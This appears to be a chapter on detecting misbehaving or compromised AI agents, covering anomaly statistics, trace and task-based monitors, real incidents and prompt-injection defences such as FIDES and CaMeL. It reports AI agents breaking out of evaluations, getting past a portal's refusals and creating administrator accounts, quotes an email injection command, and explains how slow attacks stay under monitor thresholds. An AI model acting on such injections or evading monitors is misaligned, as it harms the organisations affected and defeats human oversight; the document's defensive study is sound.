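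An exponentially weighted average keeps a memory of recent hours. After each hour, the software updates a running value *E*:

E = α × (latest count) + (1 − α) × (previous E)

With α set to 0.2, each hour counts 80% as much as the one after it. The running value varies less than the hourly counts. Its standard deviation is σ√(α/(2 − α)), or 3.3 calls, so the three-sigma limit is 50. If the running value starts at 40 and the agent makes 55 calls every hour, the value rises to 43, 45.4, 47.3, 48.9 and then 50.1, passing the limit in the fifth hour.

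CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the excess over a reference level and never lets the total fall below zero:

S = max(0, previous S + latest count − reference)

Operators usually set the reference halfway between the normal average and the smallest level worth detecting. To detect a rise from 40 to 50, the reference is 45. Each hour at 55 then adds 10 to the sum. With a threshold of 50, the sum reaches 50 in the fifth hour and passes it in the sixth, when the software raises an alarm.

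Real counts would fluctuate around 55. With the usual standard deviation of 10, about one hour in 15 would exceed 70 by chance, so the three-sigma rule would also raise an alarm, after 15 hours on average. CUSUM would take about six hours. If hourly counts are independent and normally distributed, CUSUM with these settings would also raise fewer false alarms during healthy activity, about one every 930 hours compared with one every 740 for the three-sigma rule. Both methods would raise false alarms more often on real call counts, which have a longer upper tail.

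CUSUM also detects the slow attack in which someone raises the agent's rate by one call an hour each working day. Ignoring random variation, the sum passes the alarm threshold of 50 on the eighth working day if the reference is fixed at 45, and on the ninth if the reference stays five calls above the rolling 20-day average.

These methods are slower to detect sudden bursts. One hour at 90 calls adds 45 to the CUSUM, leaving it below the threshold. The same hour raises the exponentially weighted average to exactly 50, which is at its limit but not over it. Both would raise an alarm only in the second hour. An operator who wants to catch both patterns should run a single-hour test alongside one of the cumulative ones.

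CUSUM depends heavily on a correct average. If the company gains a supplier and the agent's normal rate rises from 40 to 46, then on the same assumptions healthy activity sets off an alarm about every 26 hours instead of every 930, until someone corrects the average. CUSUM is also slow to detect very small increases. An attacker who adds five calls an hour, or 70 a day, sets off the alarm after about 38 working hours on average. An attacker who adds one call an hour can continue for about 400 hours, nearly six weeks, and the eventual alarm is hard to tell from a false one. A record of payees might expose either attacker sooner.

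### Normal for a machine, odd for a person

An agent may routinely make two requests a second at 3 a.m. If those requests come from an employee's account, a program is almost certainly using the account, because nobody works that fast by hand.

The distinction fails when an agent works under an employee's login. The employee then appears to work all night at a speed no person could reach. If the software adds this activity to the employee's baseline, a thief who uses the login at 3 a.m. a month later will look normal. Giving the agent its own identity protects both baselines.

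The hour at which an agent runs often depends on what triggered it. An agent that responds to email for a London company will work at night if suppliers in Tokyo write to it then. For such an agent, it is more useful to compare each run with its trigger than to look at the hour alone. A run at 02:10 is routine if it follows an email received at 02:09, but unusual if no trigger was recorded.

Timing is also a weak sign of indirect prompt injection. An instruction hidden in a PDF takes effect when the agent reads it, and the invoice agent normally reads its PDFs between 06:00 and 20:00, so most injected activity would happen during those hours. Unusual hours are better evidence of a stolen credential, because a thief chooses when to use it. But a careful thief who knows the agent's schedule can avoid unusual hours, so adding a fixed number of points for off-hours activity mainly protects against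 careless thieves.

Spikes in volume have several innocent explanations, and each leaves a different pattern in the log:

- In a **retry loop**, the agent repeats the same call because it keeps failing. The log shows errors, identical arguments and one invoice. Many programs double the wait after each failure, so the gaps may run 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds.
- In a **backlog**, the agent handles many different invoices, makes about the usual 2.5 calls for each, and stops when the queue is empty. A queue of 300 invoices would take 750 calls, or more than eight hours at the night rate.
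- A **scheduled job** starts at the same minute each day or month, and its size varies little from one run to the next.

Such patterns can prevent some false alarms, but an attack may produce them too. If an injected instruction made the agent pay 36 fraudulent invoices, the agent would make about 2.5 calls for each, just as it would with a backlog. The usual ratio therefore rules out a retry loop but not fraud. To tell fraud from a backlog, the operator again needs to know which invoices staff queued.

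### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. At its peak, the group's activity involved thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Two operations per second would be 7,200 an hour, 80 times the invoice agent's rate on its unusual night.

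Anthropic used this tempo as evidence that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people mainly chose targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the human review took five to twenty minutes.

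Anthropic also found that much more data went into the model than text came out, which the company took as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person.

These measures are much better at telling a machine from a person than a spy from a legitimate user. A coding agent that reads a large program and writes a ten-line fix also takes in far more than it puts out, and an authorised security test can be just as fast. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that the 80 to 90% estimate is disputed.

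Anthropic itself detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes the detection to the attack's sustained nature. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how late the detection was. According to the report, the group avoided notice long enough to launch its operation. Anthropic has since begun prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

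### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, which was testing the models' hacking abilities in an environment it intended to be isolated. OpenAI's August technical report includes the dates of the company's own alerts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
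|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network entry points in turn | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Sustained high-volume activity by agents made an internal software server unavailable, and an alert followed the next day | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server, and took it offline |
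| 7 July | Conditions for testing had changed after several fixes | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI had not yet noticed the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls | Responders found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and stopped the evaluations |

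OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion a week after it ended and four days after the victim, Hugging Face, made it public. The two companies confirmed the link by comparing evidence. OpenAI's responders had found credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation.

The alerts came much earlier, with the port sweep two weeks before the intrusion and the server failure about one week before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing or failing to act on several such signs, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

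Context probably made the first alert easy to dismiss. A port sweep by an accounting agent would be alarming, but an agent in a hacking test has a plausible reason to perform one. Although the activity did come from an evaluation, the agents could still have been exceeding the limits of the test.

In the server failure, high volume attracted attention only after it had overloaded a machine, so the server's capacity acted as the alarm threshold. OpenAI then dealt with the compromised server, but the incident response leaders did not yet recognise the significance of the agents' communication with one another. A volume alert can lead responders to the overloaded machine while the cause continues elsewhere.

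On 20 July the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. If an agent should never create administrator accounts, the first one justifies an alarm. The operator can set a rule like this without estimating averages and variances, but has to think of it in advance.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The longest delay of the three cases followed an incident in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The government said the incident did not appear to affect personal Medicare details, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

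The access happened at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, according to documents later tabled in the Australian parliament (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government had first given the date as 18 June. Time zones may explain the difference, because 4 a.m. in Canberra on 19 June was 11 a.m. on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The request therefore came at night for the portal's owner but during the day for the agent's. A public statistics site may also have legitimate visitors in every time zone, so an alarm based on Australian office hours would have been unreliable.

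No published account describes a timing or volume alert on either side. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, which it counts as 54 days after the access. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* also reports OpenAI's statement that it learned of the incident only in August. OpenAI found the access in a retrospective review, which covered billions of evaluation and training runs, according to Information Age. The company had begun reviewing misaligned model activity after the Hugging Face intrusion.

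Another 30 days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Faster monitoring could have shortened only the first 54 days of this delay. The rest came from OpenAI's choices about whom to tell and how, and from the way the agency handled its mail.

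It is hard to judge whether better statistics would have helped, because outsiders cannot tell how many requests the OpenAI agent made or how quickly. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* on 25 September that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. He also reported that some security researchers questioned whether the access was a hack at all.

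If the government's account is right, the number of refusals may have been a better warning sign than the total number of requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal was clearly refusing the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around the refusals. It is normal for a research agent to receive one refusal and move on, but an agent that keeps trying the same site after several refusals deserves attention, even if it makes only 20 requests, all during the working day.

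Reviewing old records can reveal incidents that live monitoring missed, if the company has kept the records and has a reason to search them. Anthropic did this after the Hugging Face intrusion. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had examined hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

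At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this allowed OpenAI to notify the government of New South Wales within 48 hours of another case of improper access. The 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI itself, and a single case does not show how many incidents the new system misses. Kwon said the alarm goes off when a model interacts with the internet in an unexpected way, so a single request at any hour can trigger it.

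## Unusual sequences of actions

An invoice agent reads a supplier's PDF, looks up the supplier's bank details in the payment system and pays the invoice. An hour later it reads another PDF, with a notice that the supplier has changed banks. The agent replaces the bank details on file with those in the PDF, then pays.

| Step | Ordinary run | Altered run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice PDF | Read the invoice PDF |
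| 2 | Look up the supplier's bank details | Change the supplier's bank details |
| 3 | Pay | Pay |

Each run makes two calls to the payment system during working hours and at the usual speed, so timing and volume scores cannot distinguish the runs. The individual actions are also routine. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details about once a working day, when accounts staff send it an approved request, an alarm on every change would produce about one false alarm per working day.

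Only the position of the change in the sequence is new. The agent made 11,200 calls in four weeks, which covers 4,480 invoices at 2.5 calls each, and for every invoice it looked up the bank details after reading the PDF. If the payment system has five tools and the software adds one imaginary observation for each, a change at that point has a probability of 1 in 4,485 and scores 12.1 bits, while a look-up scores almost zero.

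Counting how often one step follows another works for a short, fixed job. It raises false alarms when an agent can do the same work in several orders, and it doesn't account for what the calls contain.

### Rules derived from past runs

*TraceAegis*, from researchers at the National University of Singapore and the financial technology company Ant Group, deals with both problems. It learns from an agent's past normal runs and checks new ones in four steps:

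1. The software gives every tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in any run. Tools that the agent calls in either order end up on the same level.
2. It splits each run into short units with one tool from each level.
3. A language model reads each unit and writes a rule linking the agent's action to the conditions that led to it. It then merges similar rules.
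4. For a new run, the software checks whether each unit has occurred before. If so, a language model compares the conditions with the rule. Failing either check makes the run an anomaly.

One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult them in either order. Splitting the run into one unit per department makes the order irrelevant. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the structural check but break the rule about conditions.

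The altered invoice run would fail the structural check, because the agent has never read an invoice, changed bank details and then paid. But splitting can also discard useful information. Suppose staff once approved a change during a payment, and the agent read the invoice, looked up the supplier, changed its details and paid. If the look-up and the change share a level, the software splits that run into "read, look up, pay" and "read, change, pay". The second unit matches the altered run, so the altered run would pass. Only the rule about conditions could then catch it, and that comparison is lenient, because the instructions count two sets of conditions as a match if they have one similar item in common.

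The researchers tested the hospital agent and a purchasing agent for a car maker, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had calls in an unfamiliar order, and the rest had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as a request for a supplier audit service sent to the equipment division. For comparison, they used five language models on their own. The researchers published no false-positive rates, but their precision, recall and accuracy figures imply the rates below for the models with the best and worst average results.

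| Model and agent | Detected by the model alone | Detected with *TraceAegis* | False positives, model alone | False positives with *TraceAegis* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, hospital | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, hospital | 76% | 93% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B, purchasing | 35% | 71% | 1% | 22% |

The method detected more anomalies in every case, but in purchasing it also raised more false alarms with four of the five models. The purchasing anomalies it missed all had actions in a familiar order. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught all 150 purchasing runs with actions in an unfamiliar order and missed 20 of the 150 with the wrong content. With Gemma, it missed 86 of the 150 with the wrong content.

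The researchers also tried the system on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities while an internal team attacked the agent. In one attack, a planted configuration file made the agent write its report before running its final checks. The system detected 132 of 140 such disruptions. The researchers gave no count of false alarms in this trial, and the paper has no section on limitations. One limitation of the design is that it never removes a learned relationship between tools, so a compromised run that enters the history stays there, whereas a rolling baseline would eventually drop it.

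### A verifier trained on planted errors

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to find the first faulty step in a run, so that an agent could retry from that point instead of starting again. Training a model to do this requires many faulty runs with the error marked. Existing collections held mostly expert demonstrations, so the team made its own collection of faulty runs.

The researchers started with successful runs of 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical environments. They inserted an error at a chosen step in each run, so they knew where it was, and had a language model write the remaining steps to follow from it. About a third of the errors made the task fail through flawed reasoning or a wrong tool call. Another third added loops or detours, and the rest had the agent carry on when the task was impossible or already finished.

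This produced 31,742 faulty runs, which the researchers paired with the originals. They used most of the pairs to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to classify runs as faulty or not and give the number of the first faulty step. On the remaining 10%, the model had an average precision of 83% and recall (the share of faulty runs it detected) of 82%. Without the training, these figures were 79% and 69%.

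Training helped much more with locating errors. The trained model identified the right step and described the error in 54% of cases, compared with 6% for the untrained one. The researchers required a description because models could score about 71% when judged on the step number alone, often without finding the actual error. They still accepted descriptions that only loosely resembled the right answer.

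Liu and colleagues gave no false-positive rate, but their precision suggests that about one alarm in six was wrong in a test where half of the runs were faulty. The largest model they compared had 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's leading models would do without special training.

Two further tests exposed weaknesses. When the researchers left the simulated physical environments out of training, the model still detected errors in those environments almost as well, but it located only 38% of them instead of 53%. Increasing the training set from 50,000 to 60,000 runs lowered the share of located errors from 61% to 54%. The researchers attribute this drop to negative transfer, in which extra training examples make a model worse at the task.

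All the planted errors are mistakes rather than attacks. The altered invoice run contains no loop or failed call, and it ends with a successful payment, so it resembles few of the training examples. The model might still treat the change of bank details as flawed reasoning. But it checks runs at fixed intervals, and a check after every third step would come too late. The company can restore the old bank details, but it may not get the money back.

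### Tracking the task the user authorised

An agent can also do every step competently and still stray from its task. For example, it might change one setting as asked and then review the whole configuration. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) therefore compares each run with the user's request instead of with past runs. Its monitor, RGE, is named after the three things it scores: whether the agent stays within its role, keeps pursuing the same goal, and has evidence for what it does.

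Before the run, a language model turns the request into a short list of things that must be true when the task is complete. After each step, the model fills in a form with fixed choices, such as whether the step is fully consistent, mildly unusual, weakly consistent or inconsistent with the agent's role. Fixed formulas turn the answers into deviations for role, goal and evidence (*r*, *g* and *e*), each between 0 and 1, and combine them:

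u = 0.34r + 0.33g + 0.33e + 0.25φ

The extra term φ is above zero only when all three deviations exceed 0.40. The monitor then updates a running total:

D = 0.85 × (previous D) + u

It raises an alarm when *D* reaches 0.65, and certain combinations of answers can trigger one sooner. He and colleagues chose these constants by judgement before testing and did not change them during it.

In one example, an agent has to set a computer's volume to maximum. It finishes at step 4 but keeps taking confirmation steps. Step 5 scores 0.47 and step 6 scores 0.38, and neither is high enough to trigger an alarm by itself. But at step 6 the total is 0.85 × 0.47 + 0.38, or 0.78, so the monitor raises an alarm.

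For the altered invoice run, the result depends on how the language model interprets the change of bank details. It might judge the change to be off-task and outside the agent's role. Or it might accept the PDF's explanation and treat the change as a necessary step before payment. Plausible answers for each reading, put through the paper's formulas, give these scores for step 2:

| | Change judged off-task | Change judged necessary |
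|---|---|---|
| Role deviation | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Goal deviation | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Evidence deviation | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Combined score *u* | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Alarm? | Yes | No |

The arithmetic is easy to audit, but the decision still depends on how the model interprets a document that a fraudster may have written to influence it.

To test the monitor, He and colleagues produced 248 runs from 80 published tasks involving desktop software, company filings and hospital records. In 80 runs the agent did the task faithfully. In 81 it did so up to a chosen step, then received an instruction to depart from the task. The other 87 were "pseudo-consistent", meaning the agent seemed to make progress but left something undone, relied on weak evidence or continued after finishing.

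| Result | With GPT-4o | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Departures detected | 78 of 81 | 78 of 81 |
| Pseudo-consistent runs detected | 32 of 87 | 27 of 87 |
| False alarms on faithful runs | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Eighty faithful runs are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even with no false alarms in 80 runs, the true rate could be nearly 4%.

Most of the missed runs were pseudo-consistent. With GPT-4o, the monitor caught 30 of 31 such runs in desktop tasks but only 2 of 56 in the other two areas. Desktop software usually shows when a task is complete, so extra actions stand out. An analyst reading company filings may have good reason to check a figure again, and nothing outside the agent's own account shows when the work is finished. He et al. conclude that changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the monitor lacks the necessary evidence.

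The researchers compared RGE with five versions of existing tools, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Averaged over three models, RGE scored 86% on departures. A tool with three fixed safety rules scored zero, and language models judging general safety scored about 30%, whether they saw one step, three steps or the whole run. The fifth method scored 66%, but it raised alarms on almost 97% of the faithful runs. Developers built these tools for other purposes, and the researchers caution against attributing the gaps to any one feature of RGE.

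An earlier experiment in the paper tested whether single steps reveal a departure. It applied nine measures, such as how complex a command looks, to 216 runs. The best measure had an AUC of 73%. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%. Scoring whole runs on role, goal and evidence gave an AUC of at least 97%.

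This comparison exaggerates the difference. The single-step test counted every step of a departing run as bad, including the early steps shared with a faithful run. If departures began halfway through on average, even a perfect detector of bad steps would score only about 75%. With role alone, whole-run scoring already reached an AUC between 92% and 98%, so much of the improvement may come from scoring whole runs instead of single steps.

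The monitor also needs each action's result to score it, so it cannot stop the step that triggers the alarm. In desktop tasks, its alarms came on average 0.8 steps after the departure began. In the altered run, an alarm at the change of bank details would prevent the payment, but an alarm one step later would not. Monitoring requires a language-model call for every step and uses a total of about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens each time.

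### Unlike the past or unlike the task

An action can be anomalous relative to the agent's history, as in *TraceAegis*, or relative to its current task, as in RGE. The verifier from Liu and colleagues also takes the task as input, but it is trained to recognise particular kinds of error, which makes it closer to misuse detection. Four runs of the invoice agent show how these comparisons differ.

| Run | Like the agent's past? | Like its task? |
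|---|---|---|
| Reads an invoice, looks up the supplier and pays | Yes | Yes |
| Compares all suppliers' bank details with a list from the bank, at the finance director's request | No | Yes |
| Exports the supplier list, as it does every month for the auditors, while paying one invoice | Yes | No |
| Reads an invoice, changes the bank details and pays | No | No |

The bank-details check is new but authorised. A history-based system would flag it, while a task-based system that had received the director's request would accept it. When the task changes, He and colleagues discard the old list of requirements and start again from the new request. The monitor therefore needs a reliable way to identify who sent the request. If text in a PDF can pass for a new task, the monitor will check the agent's actions against the attacker's instructions.

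The export follows the same steps as the agent's monthly routine, so a structural check may accept it even though it serves the wrong purpose. A rule about conditions would help only if it required the auditors to ask for the export first. A task-based system can compare the export directly with the request to pay one invoice.

One of RGE's tests supports this claim. He et al. kept faithful runs unchanged but replaced their task descriptions with those of other harmless tasks. With Qwen3.5-9B, the monitor gave the mismatched runs higher scores, with an AUC of at least 96% in all three areas.

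Snowflake, a data-platform company, examined about 6,000 sessions in which its staff were testing security. Its monitoring system at first found risky activity by every participant. Once the system took account of what each person was authorised to test, it raised no alerts. This prevented many false alarms, but a mistaken or overly broad authorisation could also hide a real attack.

Task-based monitoring works less well when the task is vague. A change of bank details looks out of place if the task is "Pay invoice 4471", but it could be part of "deal with today's supplier messages". Task-based monitoring also offers no protection if the fraudster is the person giving the instructions. The agent's history may be more useful then, since the fraudulent task may still be unlike anything the agent has done before.

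### From planted anomalies to real ones

Researchers or testers created the anomalies used to test all three designs, and the research teams give different reasons to trust the results. *TraceAegis* cites a trial inside a company that used a working agent, but internal testers still designed the attacks, two of which the paper describes in detail.

Liu and colleagues had people review 500 of their examples. The reviewers agreed with the labelled type of error in 96% of cases and its position in 95%, and the researchers conclude that their method produces trustworthy training data. The review shows that the labels are accurate, but not that agents make the same errors without prompting. A language model also rewrote the later part of each faulty run, while the normal runs kept their original text, so the two may differ in writing style. The trained model could have learned to recognise the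 rewriting.

He and colleagues reduced that risk by using one model, Claude Opus 4.6, for all their runs. But their departures start abruptly, at the step where the agent receives its new instruction, and a real agent may depart gradually. Even in these runs the starting point was debatable. Another model, marking it independently in a small sample, chose exactly the same step 63% of the time. The researchers advise evaluating the monitor in the environment where it will run, and using its alarms to support decisions rather than as proof of malice.

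An automated judge's detection rate can change considerably from one set of runs to another, so a company that tests a judge on only one set may expect too much of it on others. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, tested five judges on 5,219 recorded runs from four public collections. One judge, JEV, detected 99% of the unsafe runs in one collection and 69% in another. GLM-5.2, a general language model, detected 77% and 31% on the same two collections.

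Snowflake provides some evidence from everyday work. Its system examined about 12,000 runs by agents working for engineering staff and flagged three people. In the one genuine case, an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled a search for computers on a network. The company now reports flagging fewer than 0.2% of about 18,000 runs a day, which could mean up to 36 flags daily. Three other models also reviewed every run in the trials, and people examined the disagreements, but Snowflake did not publish how many real cases its system missed.

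## External content in an agent's input

In the altered invoice run, the agent changed a supplier's bank details after reading a notice in a PDF. Software that monitors the order of actions can flag the change only when the agent attempts it. Software can also examine the PDF earlier, as soon as it enters the agent's input.

It helps to separate three facts about such a document:

- External content is present in the agent's input.
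- The content contains instructions.
- The content changed what the agent did.

A reviewer can usually tell from a log that external content is present. They have to interpret the text to decide whether it contains instructions, and they need some idea of what the agent would otherwise have done to show that the content changed its actions.

| PDF in the agent's input | External? | Contains instructions? | Changed what the agent did? | Harmful? |
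|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | Yes | No | Yes, it set the amount | No |
| Invoice with an inflated total | Yes | No | Yes, it set the amount | Yes |
| Invoice with a genuine notice of new bank details | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Invoice with a hidden command that the agent ignores | Yes | Yes | Not through the command | No, but someone attempted an attack |

The ordinary invoice and the inflated one have the same answers in all three columns, but only the inflated one does harm. External content is supposed to affect an invoice agent, so the operator also has to ask whether the company wanted this particular effect.

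### How indirect prompt injection works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a command for the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it uses the access its user gave it to leak the email.

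The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and any external content as a single stream of text. The program that runs the agent keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system for the developer's instructions, user for the task, assistant for the model's output, and tool for results such as the text of an email. Before each step, the program joins the list into one string and feeds it to the model. The markers that show where each message begins are part of the same string. The model can learn to treat tool messages as data, but nothing in this format forces it to.

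Conventional software can avoid the problem. For example, a program that searches a database can send the search command and a customer's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers train models to give user requests priority over tool results, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, but Costa and colleagues describe this training as a heuristic that offers no guarantees.

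A perfect separation between instructions and external content would not suit every task. If accounts staff tell the agent to deal with the requests in today's supplier emails, it has to take some instructions from those emails.

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a failure of authorisation, a version of the confused deputy problem. Chu similarly traces every surveyed attack on agents' tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion".

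### Biba's low-water-mark rule

The presence of external content can be a reason to lower trust even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. This argument is older than language models. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation, set out rules for protecting the integrity of data, which means keeping it free from improper changes. Under his low-water-mark rule, every program and every file has an integrity level. A program may read anything, but afterwards its level is

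new level = min(current level, level of the item it read)

The program may then change only items at or below its own level.

Suppose staff requests and payment records are at level 2 and supplier PDFs are at level 0. The invoice agent starts a run at level 2, reads a staff request and stays at that level. When it reads a PDF, it drops to level 0 and can no longer change payment records. Reading another staff request does not raise it again.

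The rule applies if the PDF could have influenced what the agent does next, so nobody has to judge whether the PDF is hostile. This suits language models, because an operator can rarely tell which parts of the input shaped a given output.

*APPA* (2026), a control system for agents, uses nearly the same rule. It keeps a trust level *t* for each run, together with the set *R* of people who may see the run's data. When new material arrives, APPA keeps the lower trust level and only those readers who may see both:

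(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Each tool can require a minimum trust level. New material can lower a run's level or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

Applied strictly, the rule would make the invoice agent almost useless. The agent reads a supplier PDF in 98% of its runs, and in all of those it would need a person's approval to pay anything. Later designs are meant to keep the protection while letting agents do more of their work.

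### How FIDES tracks untrusted data

Taint tracking labels individual pieces of data as well as a whole run. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of such labels in 1976. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft use the same approach in FIDES, a system that controls what passes between an agent's model and its tools.

FIDES labels every item as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. A second label lists who may read the item. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two.

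With FIDES, the invoice agent could pay invoice 4471 as follows:

1. The agent fetches the PDF. Because the text is untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable. The planner, the model that chooses each action, receives only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks a second, quarantined model to find the total. This model has no tools, so an instruction in the PDF cannot make it do anything except give a wrong answer. FIDES stores the answer in another untrusted variable.
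3. The planner looks up the supplier's bank details in the payment system, which is a trusted source.
4. The planner requests a payment to that account for the amount in the variable. FIDES checks the request against the company's policy, then makes the payment or blocks it.

The notice about new bank details never reaches the planner, so it cannot prompt the planner to change them. But the company's policy still has to specify which parts of a payment must be trusted. If every part must be, FIDES will block this payment because the amount came from the PDF. If only the payee and the decision to pay must be, the payment goes through, but a dishonest supplier can inflate the total.

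In some tasks, the planner needs information from a document. It can open the variable, but the run then becomes untrusted, as under Biba's rule. It can instead request an answer from the quarantined model in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information. A policy may accept such an answer because it is too short to contain a hidden instruction. The restriction limits how much an attacker can communicate, but the answer can still be false. If the question is whether the finance director has approved an invoice, a false yes could be expensive.

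Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o as its model, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected attacks. FIDES carried out 21 without its policy checks and none with them. The ordinary agent also carried out none with the same checks. So the checks provide the security guarantee, and hiding text in variables mainly helps the agent finish its work despite them. The figures below are for tasks without an attack.

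| Share of tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A stronger model recovers some of the loss, with FIDES completing 68% of the travel tasks when it used OpenAI's o1. Banking is harder because 44% of its tasks require the agent to act on what it finds, compared with 5% of workspace tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES should prevent.

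Completing a task did not always mean the agent had judged well. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, but FIDES had hidden the untrusted description. The agent judged a large payment suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password. The run broke no policy, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

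The result of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company does not know which sources future attacks will use, and if it wrongly marks one as trusted, FIDES will let instructions from that source through.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

Google DeepMind published another design, CaMeL, in 2025. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

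CaMeL also uses two models, as TechSpot explains. A privileged model, which sees no raw emails or documents, writes a plan as a short program in a reduced version of Python, with lines such as "email = get_last_email()". A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools or memory. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. If a sensitive action would use a value from untrusted content, the interpreter can block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

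CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in when it plans. FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time and can open a variable, but doing so brings restrictions. CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program first, including any branches. It could write "if the invoice is a duplicate, stop; otherwise pay", but it could not handle "do whatever the supplier's email asks", because it would need the email's contents to write the steps.

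*SecureClaw* (2026) tests CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and had a low rate of successful attacks. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to their own set-up, so the 30% may understate what CaMeL can do.

TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), and CaMeL completed broadly similar shares of AgentDojo tasks, but TACIT did so without separating the planner from the rest of the agent. Its one recorded failure involved hotel reviews in which an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel. The agent still booked the right hotel, but it quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack.

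CaMeL's protection also depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some Python features, including error handling and programs' ability to inspect themselves, make this tracking hard to verify. It recommends a simpler, purpose-built language with bounded loops.

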